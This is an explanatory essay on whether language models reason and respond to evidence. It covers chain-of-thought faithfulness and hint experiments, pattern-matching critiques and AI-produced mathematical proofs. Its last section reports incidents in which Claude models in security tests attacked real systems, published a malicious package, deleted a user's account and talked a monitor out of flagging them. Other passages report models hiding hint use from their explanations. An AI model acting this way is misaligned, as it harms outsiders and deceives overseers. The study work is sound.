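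Models need their written reasoning more when a problem is too hard to solve without it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested such cases in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It gave models clues to mathematics problems that the models could not otherwise solve. Some clues were puzzles that the models could not work out without writing. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found at most three in which the model neither showed its work on the clue nor mentioned using it. METR had prompted the models to use the clues, which might have encouraged openness. Dhoot did not prompt models to use the hints and found a similar pattern, with undisclosed use of complex hints close to the rate expected without a hint and never more than 5 points above it.

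Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that meaningless filler text before an answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46 to 57 per cent on one task and from 72 to 82 per cent on another. The filler contains no reasoning, so the model must have done the extra computation internally. As models improve, they will need written reasoning for fewer problems.

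### Causes and commitments

On a causal view of basing, a stated reason is a basis for a conclusion only if it helped produce or sustain that conclusion. Barez and colleagues retell a case in which a model's stated reasoning clearly fails this test. The model received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and it wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8. An analysis of its internal computation showed that it had chosen 0.8 because that would lead to 4, so the derivation was not its basis for the answer.

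The professor's opinion is a less clear case. Someone who hears that a restaurant is good may read the menu more favourably and then choose the restaurant because of the menu. If they mention only the menu, they leave out an influence on their choice but still give a reason for which they chose. The indirect effects that Zaman and Srivastava measured fit this description. On the causal view, an omitted hint therefore shows that the stated reasons were not the whole basis for the answer, but only a further experiment could show that they were no part of it. The position of an option is a different case, because it can cause a choice without being anyone's reason for it.

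Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that language models systematically lack a proper basing relation. In one set of experiments, a model recommended changes to computer programs that often helped, but only 41 per cent of its explanations of why they would help matched what happened. In another set, it correctly diagnosed 90 per cent of problems with training a neural network but chose an effective remedy for only 60 per cent. These failures are weak evidence about basing. A doctor who prescribes an effective drug because of a mistaken theory still bases the prescription on that theory. To show that the model's explanation was not the basis for its recommendation, Chacón Sartori would have to change the explanation and find that the recommendation stayed the same.

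In *Making It Explicit* (1994), the philosopher Robert Brandom treats an assertion as a commitment to defend a claim when challenged, accept what follows from it and withdraw it if an objection succeeds. On this account of reasons, how a model arrived at its stated reason matters less than whether it stands by it. Some philosophers in this tradition doubt that language models can make commitments at all. Chacón Sartori cites Sambrotta (2025), who argues that the models follow statistical patterns rather than the norms of inference. But a tester can check whether a model's behaviour fits those norms without settling that dispute.

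The hint experiments are a poor test of Brandom's view because they stop at the first answer, without telling the model that its derivation contains a false step and checking whether it withdraws the conclusion. The experiments in earlier sections are closer to such a test. Claude fell short of the view's standard when it wrote that a molecule was not an isopropyl ester and then submitted that ester as its answer. The models that abandoned their answer about the capital of Spain to please a friend also fell short, because no objection to that answer had succeeded.

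A stated reason also commits a model in other cases. If it rejects a job applicant as overqualified, it should reject anyone else with the same CV. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B assess identical CVs under different names and found that a name's apparent ethnicity and gender changed the course of the reasoning. A model that calls one applicant overqualified but interviews another with the same CV breaks this commitment. This is also a failure on the causal view, because the name influenced the decision and the explanation left it out.

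The two views diverge when a good reason arrives after the answer. A student might copy an answer from a friend and later come to understand the proof. Brandom would accept the proof as the student's reason if the student would now drop the answer on finding an error in it. A causal theorist can agree, but only if the proof now sustains the belief. If the student would find some other excuse to keep the answer, the proof does not sustain the belief on the causal view, and the student has not really committed to the proof on Brandom's. In practice, both views therefore call for the same test, which is to defeat the stated reason and see whether the reasoner drops the conclusion. Brandom's view has the advantage that anyone can run this test in conversation, without access to the model's internal computation. Its weakness is that a model could defend its reasons well when challenged, while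 some unstated factor decides its answers in the cases nobody challenges.

### People also misreport their reasons

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. 40 per cent of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only 12 per cent chose the one on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected their choice when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with plausible general theories rather than by observing how they decided.

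Language models do something very similar. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it combined an approximate sum with other calculations learned in training. Barez and colleagues report that, when asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one. Textbooks explain addition this way, and it may be the only explanation the model had available.

Nobody concludes from the stocking study that people cannot respond to reasons, so a model's false account of its reasoning does not show that the model cannot either. The closest parallel is with the early models Turpin tested, which were also influenced by position and also failed to mention it. The comparison is weaker for a model that follows a professor's opinion, because the opinion is an obvious thing to cite and remains in the model's context while it writes. The comparison doesn't fit at all when a model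 discusses the hint in its private reasoning but leaves it out of its explanation to the user.

The comparison also doesn't make the explanations any more reliable. A shop that wanted to know why customers chose a pair of stockings would learn more by rearranging the display than by asking them. Many researchers still rely on the reasons models give. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on written reasoning, and it classified 21.7 per cent as making central claims that depended on the reasoning being a true account of how the model reached its answer. Among the papers on medicine, the figure was 14 out of 35.

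## Altered problems, new proofs and the charge of pattern matching

A model that misreports its reasoning may still have reasoned, but some critics make the more radical charge that language models do not reason at all and only reproduce familiar patterns. Suppose a model reads that a red lamp is shining on a wall and answers that the wall may not be red. On this view, it does so because the question resembles others in its training text, and it would give the same answer in a similar-looking case where the lamp made no difference. In 2021, critics summed up the charge by calling such models "stochastic parrots". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

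### A table of every conversation

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds intelligent conversations by looking up its replies in a giant table. The table lists every possible exchange up to a certain length, with a sensible reply to each. All the intelligence belongs to the people who filled in the table. As Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Block meant the machine as a counterexample to the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation.

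This argument also applies to counterfactual tests. The table can have one row in which the wall looks red, another that adds a red lamp and a third in which the lamp has a dead bulb, each with the right answer. For any finite set of questions, some table would pass, however carefully the tester varies the evidence.

The usual reply is that no such table could exist. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, there are 10<sup>90</sup> possible strings of 30 words, and Pollock thought no reasoner could store that many probabilities. The reply is a good one for testers, who have to explain the behaviour of real machines. It does not refute Block, who needed only a conceivable machine to show that giving good answers is not the same as being intelligent.

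It also suggests choosing test questions at random after the machine is finished, since a machine could pass a test published in advance with a short table of answers. If each question asks for the sum of two numbers of up to ten digits, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible questions, and a table with a trillion entries would contain a given one with a probability of one in a hundred million. A machine that answers a thousand of them correctly is therefore calculating somehow.

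Another reply is to look at what is inside the system, which is rows of text in Block's machine but inferences and defeaters in OSCAR. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not tables either. The models memorise some of their training text word for word, but their capacity to do so is limited, and they write text that appears nowhere in it. Millière and Buckner also reject the argument that a model trained to predict the next token can only predict tokens, because how a system learned does not fully describe what it does.

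### Changed numbers and irrelevant clauses

Many sceptics now make the subtler claim that language models interpolate, doing well on problems close to their training examples and badly on problems further away. Take the well-known riddle about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers. If a model answers that they weigh the same even when there are two kilograms of feathers, it has recognised the riddle without comparing the weights. According to Millière and Buckner, models that could solve advanced mathematical problems still failed on variations of this kind.

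Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, applied the idea to a popular set of school arithmetic problems by turning them into templates, so that a program could change the names and numbers without changing the method of solution. The models' scores varied between versions and were often lower than on the original problems, which suggests that some models had seen the originals in training. The researchers also added clauses that sounded relevant but were not. For example, when a problem about how many kiwis someone picked included the detail that some were smaller than average, some models subtracted the smaller ones.

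Critics replied that scores on different sets of questions vary by chance, and that new numbers can make the arithmetic harder. The irrelevant clauses are better evidence of pattern matching, because a reasoner that understood the problem should have ignored them. But school problems rarely mention a fact for no reason, so a pupil might also wonder whether to count the small kiwis.

A larger dispute followed in 2025 over *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which Shojaee and colleagues gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The same method works for any number of discs. The models solved small puzzles, but their accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size, even when the prompt included the method. The researchers took this as a sign that the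 models lacked a general ability to reason.

Critics objected that the test measured whether models could write long answers without a slip. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, or 32,767 moves for 15 discs, and the models had to write out every one. A model that made one slip in 10,000 moves on average would produce a perfect list only about 4 per cent of the time. Critics also noticed that some of the larger puzzles about crossing a river in a small boat had no solution, but models still lost marks for not solving them.

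These objections do not account for the whole result. The models failed some solvable river-crossing puzzles that needed far fewer moves than the Tower of Hanoi puzzles they could solve. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so one would expect a model that interpolates to show this difference.

The models in both papers are now well behind the best. Current models can still get altered problems wrong when familiar content interferes, as the gene names did for the AI scientists.

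People have the same weakness, which psychologists call a content effect. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and they find it easier to check a rule about under-age drinkers than a rule of the same form about letters and numbers. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment by Lampinen and colleagues (2024) in which language models made similar errors. Such errors show that a model's reasoning is less dependable than its best performances suggest, but not that it cannot reason.

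### A theorem nobody had proved

A tester who alters an old problem can never be sure that the new version is far enough from the training examples. An open mathematical problem avoids this difficulty, because nobody has written down the solution.

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof by one of its internal models that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. OpenAI released another proof later that day. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square matrix (a grid of numbers), the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger matrices, both are sums of products containing one number from each row and column, but half of the products in the determinant have a minus sign. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* gives the example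 of a 13 × 13 matrix, for which each sum has more than six billion products.

Mathematicians have long known a shortcut for the determinant, but nobody had found one for the permanent. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on a blog he shares with Bill Gasarch. Suppose a calculation may use only additions, multiplications and constants, and may reuse its intermediate results. If the number of steps it needs for an *n* × *n* matrix grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, theorists count it as efficient. Anthropic's model proved that the permanent needs at least this many steps, where *c* is a positive constant and *n* is large:

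2<sup>*c*(log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup></sup>

For any fixed *k*, *n*<sup>*k*</sup> equals 2<sup>*k* log *n*</sup> (with logarithms to base 2). Since (log *n*)<sup>4/3</sup> is log *n* multiplied by (log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>, the bound is *n* raised to the power *c*(log *n*)<sup>1/3</sup>. This exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, which makes it slightly weaker but leads to the same conclusion.

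In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes an exception that works like a counterfactual test of the proof. In some number systems, adding and subtracting are the same operation, so the permanent equals the determinant. The permanent is then easy to compute, and the theorem is false. A correct proof must therefore depend somewhere on the difference between plus and minus, which could easily play no role in an argument that merely looked like a proof.

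Both companies also released versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check that every step follows from the ones before it. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independently built checkers accepted Anthropic's version. A step that only looks valid will fail the check. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim, just as someone had to translate the caretaker's remark about the lamp for OSCAR.

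### What the models could have borrowed

The model could have recalled the conclusion, which Valiant had published as a conjecture decades earlier, but not the proof. Block's table could contain the proof only if whoever filled in the table had already found it.

Sometimes even the conclusion contradicted what experts expected. The time needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to some power, and theorists had tried since the 1960s to find the lowest possible power. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that it was 2. The day after the proofs about the permanent, OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4. A system that relied on resemblance to what experts had written would probably have answered 2.

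A sceptic can still say that the models recombined known techniques, and there is some evidence for this. Fortnow reports that Anthropic's proof uses a variant of a theory by Volker Strassen to split the problem into two cases, then settles one of them by diagonalisation, a very old method of argument. The two companies' proofs also appear to use similar techniques, as one would expect if those techniques were already in the literature. However, the proofs did not follow Geometric Complexity Theory, the research programme aimed directly at this problem.

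Human mathematicians also recombine known techniques. Pattern matching is a fault only when the answer does not depend on whether the reasons hold in the case at hand. Lean accepts a proof that borrows a technique only if the technique's conditions hold in the new case, so a system can borrow techniques this way and still respond to reasons.

Some of the borrowed parts were also hard to recognise. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that certain problems are hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, found that the proof relied on an unfamiliar construction. In messages quoted in *Archive for the 'Complexity' Category* (Aaronson, 2026), Moshkovitz said that it was neither of two standard constructions and called it "some alien craziness". After studying the proof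 for several weeks, Moshkovitz still described the construction as the proof's innovation.

The model must have had a good sense of which steps were worth trying, because Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and there are vastly more texts of that length than rows in Block's table. Blind search cannot explain the result, even with a checker to throw out bad steps. If it could, the sensitivity to reasons would belong mostly to the checker. A checker might still have corrected many smaller mistakes along the way. OpenAI's October release bears on this possibility, because most of its main results had no Lean version. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the proofs to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones, as Infobae reports in *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

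Fortnow and Aaronson draw different conclusions about P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly. In 2022, Fortnow wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits that he failed to imagine models finding proofs themselves within five years. He still thinks that settling P versus NP needs new techniques that AI will not invent alone. After the results of late November, Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

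The construction in the Unique Games proof counts against the general claim that models cannot invent techniques, but Fortnow's doubt is narrower. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he argues that nobody has a good approach to P versus NP, and he expects no proof in his lifetime from models or people. He is judging the problem's difficulty, so his doubt would stand even if models reasoned as well as the best mathematicians.

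### Three withdrawn papers

The October release also contained a small case of defeat. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them less than 24 hours later (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

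A wrong sign in a proof is an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a theorem without showing that it is false, so the right response is to withdraw the theorem rather than assert its negation. The other two papers had to be withdrawn too because they relied on the same faulty construction. If someone repairs it, all three results could be reinstated. OpenAI also revised 14 other papers without withdrawing them.

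Accounts differ on who noticed the error. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, says experts detected the error and the withdrawal followed. The audit and the experts may have found it separately, and the reports do not establish who was first. On either account, the model had finished the papers without correcting the mistake. The withdrawal is therefore evidence that the company responded to a defeater, but it is little evidence of whether the model would have done so if someone had pointed out the wrong sign. Lean would have rejected the faulty step, but only about 42 per cent of the main results in the release had been checked in Lean.

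### Intermediate steps inside models

Block's argument implies that a system's answers alone cannot settle how it produces them, so researchers also study the computations inside models. Millière and Buckner use the philosopher Nicholas Shea's distinction between two kinds of computation to say what these researchers should look for. A content-specific computation works only for particular inputs, as when a model has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the". Other computations apply the same procedure whatever the subject, as when someone infers *q* from "if *p* then *q*" and *p*.

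Wu and colleagues (2025) found a procedure of the second kind in a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. They trained it to find the values of variables in short programs. If a program sets *a* to 7, *b* to *a* and *c* to *b*, working out *c* means following the chain back to 7. Early in training, the network relied on shallow rules of thumb. Later it developed a mechanism that passed information along the chain in the same way for different variables and values. The researchers altered the network's internal states to confirm that its answers depended on this mechanism.

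That network had learned only one formal task, and the evidence from models trained on ordinary text is more mixed. Kim and colleagues (2025) found a general mechanism for syllogisms, which are short arguments such as "all birds fly, penguins are birds, so penguins fly". Here the conclusion is false, but it follows from the premises. However, knowledge stored elsewhere in the model could override the mechanism when an argument conflicted with that knowledge.

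Some networks fall between a table and a single general procedure. Researchers trained one network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, and they could read the state of the board from its internal numbers. When they altered those numbers to flip a piece, the network's next move changed to one that was legal on the altered board. The network therefore responded to the position, but later work suggested that it did so with many local rules, some of which conflicted, rather than one consistent method.

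Written reasoning is less useful than these experiments for finding out what happens inside a model. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which getting the right answer depended surprisingly little on whether the written steps were valid. In some of them, models did better after training on invalid or nonsensical steps. A Lean proof avoids this problem because its steps are the result, and anyone can check them without knowing how the model found them.

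Millière and Buckner conclude that whether language models reason depends partly on what reasoning is. Paul Boghossian holds that a reasoner must take its premises to support its conclusion. On demanding accounts like his, the case that language models reason is weak, because it is unclear whether they have the required attitudes. Other accounts require only general procedures that operate on structured representations. On these accounts, Millière and Buckner find increasingly suggestive evidence that language models can reason in principle, if not always in practice.

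They finished their survey in May 2026, before the proofs appeared that autumn. The proofs don't show that models meet Boghossian's standard for reasoning, but they greatly strengthen the case that models reason on less demanding accounts, because it is hard to see how a system without general procedures could find a long, valid and previously unknown argument. The findings about syllogisms and genes suggest that sceptics and defenders are often describing the same models, since a model can have a general procedure for a task and a familiar association can still override it.

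### Why proof does not settle how models treat evidence

New information can defeat most conclusions about the world, like the one about the red wall, but it can't make a valid proof invalid. Mathematicians do abandon guesses and failed approaches while looking for a proof, so the models must be able to do some of this too. But in mathematics the relevant facts are explicit, and a mistake can, at least in principle, be identified with certainty.

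The theorem about the permanent proves VP ≠ VNP, but it does not imply P ≠ NP and is only evidence for it, so a reasoner has to decide how much weight to give it. Aaronson had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent after AI models refuted a related hypothesis, and he raised it to 96 per cent after the new proofs. That increase moves the odds from 19:1 to 24:1, a likelihood ratio of about 1.26. Lean can check the proof, but it cannot check whether 1.26 is the right weight to give it.

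Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind such proofs does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming. This is plausible because the small model that Deveci and colleagues trained improved much more at constructing arguments than at judging them. The models that proved the theorems may not have this imbalance, but their proofs can't show whether they do.

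Laboratory work also has no equivalent of Lean. Nothing stopped Claude from submitting the isopropyl ester it had just ruled out, whereas Lean would have rejected a proof with a comparable step.

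## Claude models that took real systems for a simulation

In seven security tests, Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems, having assumed that the systems belonged to an exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes six of these tests, grouped into three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and a much more detailed analysis. Meta and Google have confirmed similar events, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026).

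### What the models were told and what they found

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look. Because of a configuration error, the machines did have internet access. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew this. Each model worked for 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part in the conversation.

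Claude Mythos 5 reached the internet after about 30 of its 1,881 actions. It soon planned to publish a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. When it found bot protection on PyPI's registration page, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step, it noted that publishing the package on the real PyPI would be an unacceptable attack on outsiders, but then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to the July report, its reasons included that it did not recognise the authorities behind the sites' security certificates and that the systems gave the year as 2026. Mythos 5 eventually published the package, and fifteen outside systems installed it. The model took these installations for scripted behaviour in the exercise and went on to enter a real security company's database.

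An unnamed research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, investigated the question more seriously. Its target machine shut down during the run, and while looking for that machine, the model found the internet. It used about 50,000 tokens testing whether this internet was real. The security certificates matched genuine ones, but some replies seemed to come back too fast. The model concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the whole internet. It mistook nearby machines for other competitors' targets and broke into one of them. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company, said the company was outside the exercise and stopped.

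The other two models did not think the systems were simulated. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target. It wrote that the website and its users were real, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the exercise network could reach it. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, the model downloaded user data and deleted a user's account.

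An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but another configuration error stopped the command from working, and seven later attempts also failed. It also broke into an outsider's machine, which it mistook for part of the exercise, and read one person's private information. It considered that a machine might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise in only about 1 per cent of its written reasoning.

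### How the assurance was defeated

The prompt's assurance was good evidence at first, because people who set up a test usually know whether it is online. Security exercises also tend to include realistic details, as Anthropic pointed out in July, so a website's realistic appearance is only weak evidence that it is real.

But then the models reached something that behaved like the internet. Either the testers had built a copy of the internet, or the prompt was wrong about internet access because its writer did not know how the machines were connected. The second possibility is an undercutting defeater for the prompt's assurance, and a model cannot dismiss it by citing the prompt again.

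Suppose testers build a convincing copy of the internet for one exercise in 100, and connect an exercise to the real internet by mistake in one in 1,000. At the start, a model should be 99.9 per cent sure that it is not online. Once it finds something that behaves like the internet, it must be in one of these two kinds of exercise. The odds are 10 to 1 in favour of a copy, so the probability that the internet is real has risen to about 9 per cent. Four independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a copy, would raise it to about 62 per cent. These figures are illustrative. Actual signs would count for somewhat less, because a copy good enough to produce one would probably produce the next.

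Mythos 5's reasons for discounting the signs were poor. A model's training text ends before its release, so it should expect unfamiliar certificates and a later date whether or not its surroundings are real. Mythos 5's explanation of the 15 installations was no better, because if a simulation can include outside companies reacting to the model's own package, it is hard to think of an observation that would be evidence against being in one. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized, from the lengths Mythos 5 had to go to, that this was no longer just an exercise.

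Once the registration page made it suspicious, a responsive reasoner in Mythos 5's position would have concluded that it might well be on the real internet and stopped before doing anything that could harm an outsider. Nobody was there to answer a question, so stopping to ask would have meant ending the run and reporting the conflict with the prompt. The research model had reason to do this when its target disappeared, and more reason when its own tests gave mixed results.

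Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so it needed to ask who had given permission. Anthropic's researchers later paused copies of the run and asked whether the model was authorised to use the system. It said yes 75 per cent of the time. When they asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. But when the researchers reran key moments without asking these questions, it questioned ownership or permission only 1.5 per cent of the time.

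### How much doubt should have been enough

Suppose a foreman tells a demolition worker that a building is empty, and the worker then sees a light in an upstairs window. The light may well be on a timer. The worker can still rely on what the foreman said when painting the outside walls, but not when setting off the explosives.

Many philosophers hold that the more harm a false assumption would cause, the more evidence someone needs before acting on it. Some also hold that the stakes affect whether a demolition worker knows that a building is empty, a view called pragmatic encroachment. On either view, the worker should check before setting off the explosives.

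A simple calculation shows how little doubt is needed. Let *p* be the probability that a target is real, *G* the gain from carrying on if it is simulated, and *H* the harm from carrying on if it is real. Carrying on is better than stopping only if:

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *H*

If *p*, the chance that the target is real, is 5 per cent, carrying on is justified only if the harm would be less than 19 times the gain. At 1 per cent, the limit is 99 times. A model that carries on gains only a chance to finish one test exercise, while a real attack could expose strangers' data and damage their systems. Even a 1 per cent chance that the target was real should therefore have stopped the models.

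The researchers paused a copy of Mythos 5's run just as it became suspicious of the registration page, and asked for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5 per cent. They then pointed out that it had said it would not take the step if the target were real, and asked why it was proceeding. It replied that the 5 had been "a lazy hedge" and that the true figure was 1 to 2 per cent or less. It had no reason to lower the figure, because the question contained no new evidence about the internet. Across similar exchanges, Mythos 5 withdrew its admission of possible harm 56 per cent of the time, and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

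Opus 4.7's decision to continue was even harder to justify. When the researchers asked what kind of system it was attacking, it gave an average probability of 25 per cent to a real company unconnected to the exercise. At that probability, continuing makes sense only if the possible harm is less than three times the gain.

### Misreading the evidence or pursuing the task

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it also blamed "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The September assessment says the company should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. It concludes that the models discounted evidence and acted recklessly. In these four incidents, it found no attempt by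 the models to conceal their actions and no sign of goals beyond the assigned task.

The models may have discounted the evidence because they were bad at recognising what it showed, or because pursuing the task overrode what they recognised. To test the first explanation, the researchers showed each output from the run to a separate copy of Mythos 5. The copies judged 79 per cent of the outputs to come from real systems. During the run, only 1 per cent of the model's actions were followed by a clear statement that the systems were real. The comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies did not see the earlier context. That context included an assurance that there was no internet access, so the original model had reason to require stronger evidence. The researchers also asked the copies directly, while the original model had to raise the question itself.

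A better comparison keeps the assurance in place. The researchers paused the run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it committed to publishing the package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 per cent of answers. The figure fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package. Signs that the internet was real had been accumulating throughout, so the answers moved in the wrong direction. The figure later recovered to about 30 per cent, after software condensed the model's record of its earlier work for the second time.

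The researchers also ran counterfactual tests on the models' actions. They edited the record of a run, restarted the model from that point and checked whether it carried on:

| Model | Change to the record | Carried on (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Stronger signs that the internet is real | about 45 |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host is on the public internet | 0 |
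| Research model | None | 94.5 |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100 |
| Research model | Statement in its own reasoning that the situation is real | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing that the company is years old | 67 |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice that access is not permitted | 23 |
| Opus 4.7 | Message from the operator prohibiting access | 0 |

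"Carrying on" meant something different for each model, so the figures are comparable only within a model. The research model's 94.5 per cent comes from the point where it had originally stopped, which suggests that it stopped partly by luck.

The stronger signs raised the share of replays in which Mythos 5 said that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but did not change its actions. This is a failure of reactivity, like that of the AI scientists that noticed but did not act. The plain statement did stop Mythos 5 from using the real PyPI, although in 22 per cent of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package instead. Whether the target was real therefore did matter to its decisions. But it seems to have needed proof that the target was real before it would stop, when it should have stopped unless it was almost certain that the target was simulated.

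Several results suggest that the models kept going because they were pursuing the task. When the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. When they reminded Mythos 5 to leave alone any system that the task did not name, it stopped at once in 90 per cent of replays. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40 per cent. The reminder was still in its context, but its own recent activity had apparently weakened the effect.

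A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute also supports this explanation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that it kept trying even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. It often acknowledged the risk of harm and went ahead anyway. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that the model was "very difficult to shift" once the attack had begun. Poor recognition of evidence cannot explain why a model would continue after acknowledging the risk of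 harm.

Training may have encouraged both faults. Many training environments are simulations, so a model may have learned to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. Anthropic found no single cause, but it compared the released Mythos 5 with a version that had received more alignment training, which includes impossible tasks that reward a model only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the version with more alignment training averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The training covered other things too, but the result is consistent with the idea that the drive to finish a task distorts how a model reads evidence.

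Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor, a language model that Anthropic used to check the record of the run for sabotage and reckless actions. The monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's reasoning, and about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the reasoning. It had accepted the claim that everything was simulated, although it could have checked that claim against the actions and their results.

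Newer models did better, but not reliably, in a simulated exercise based on these incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only when they had said, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The exercise therefore cannot establish how often they would mistake a real system for a simulation.
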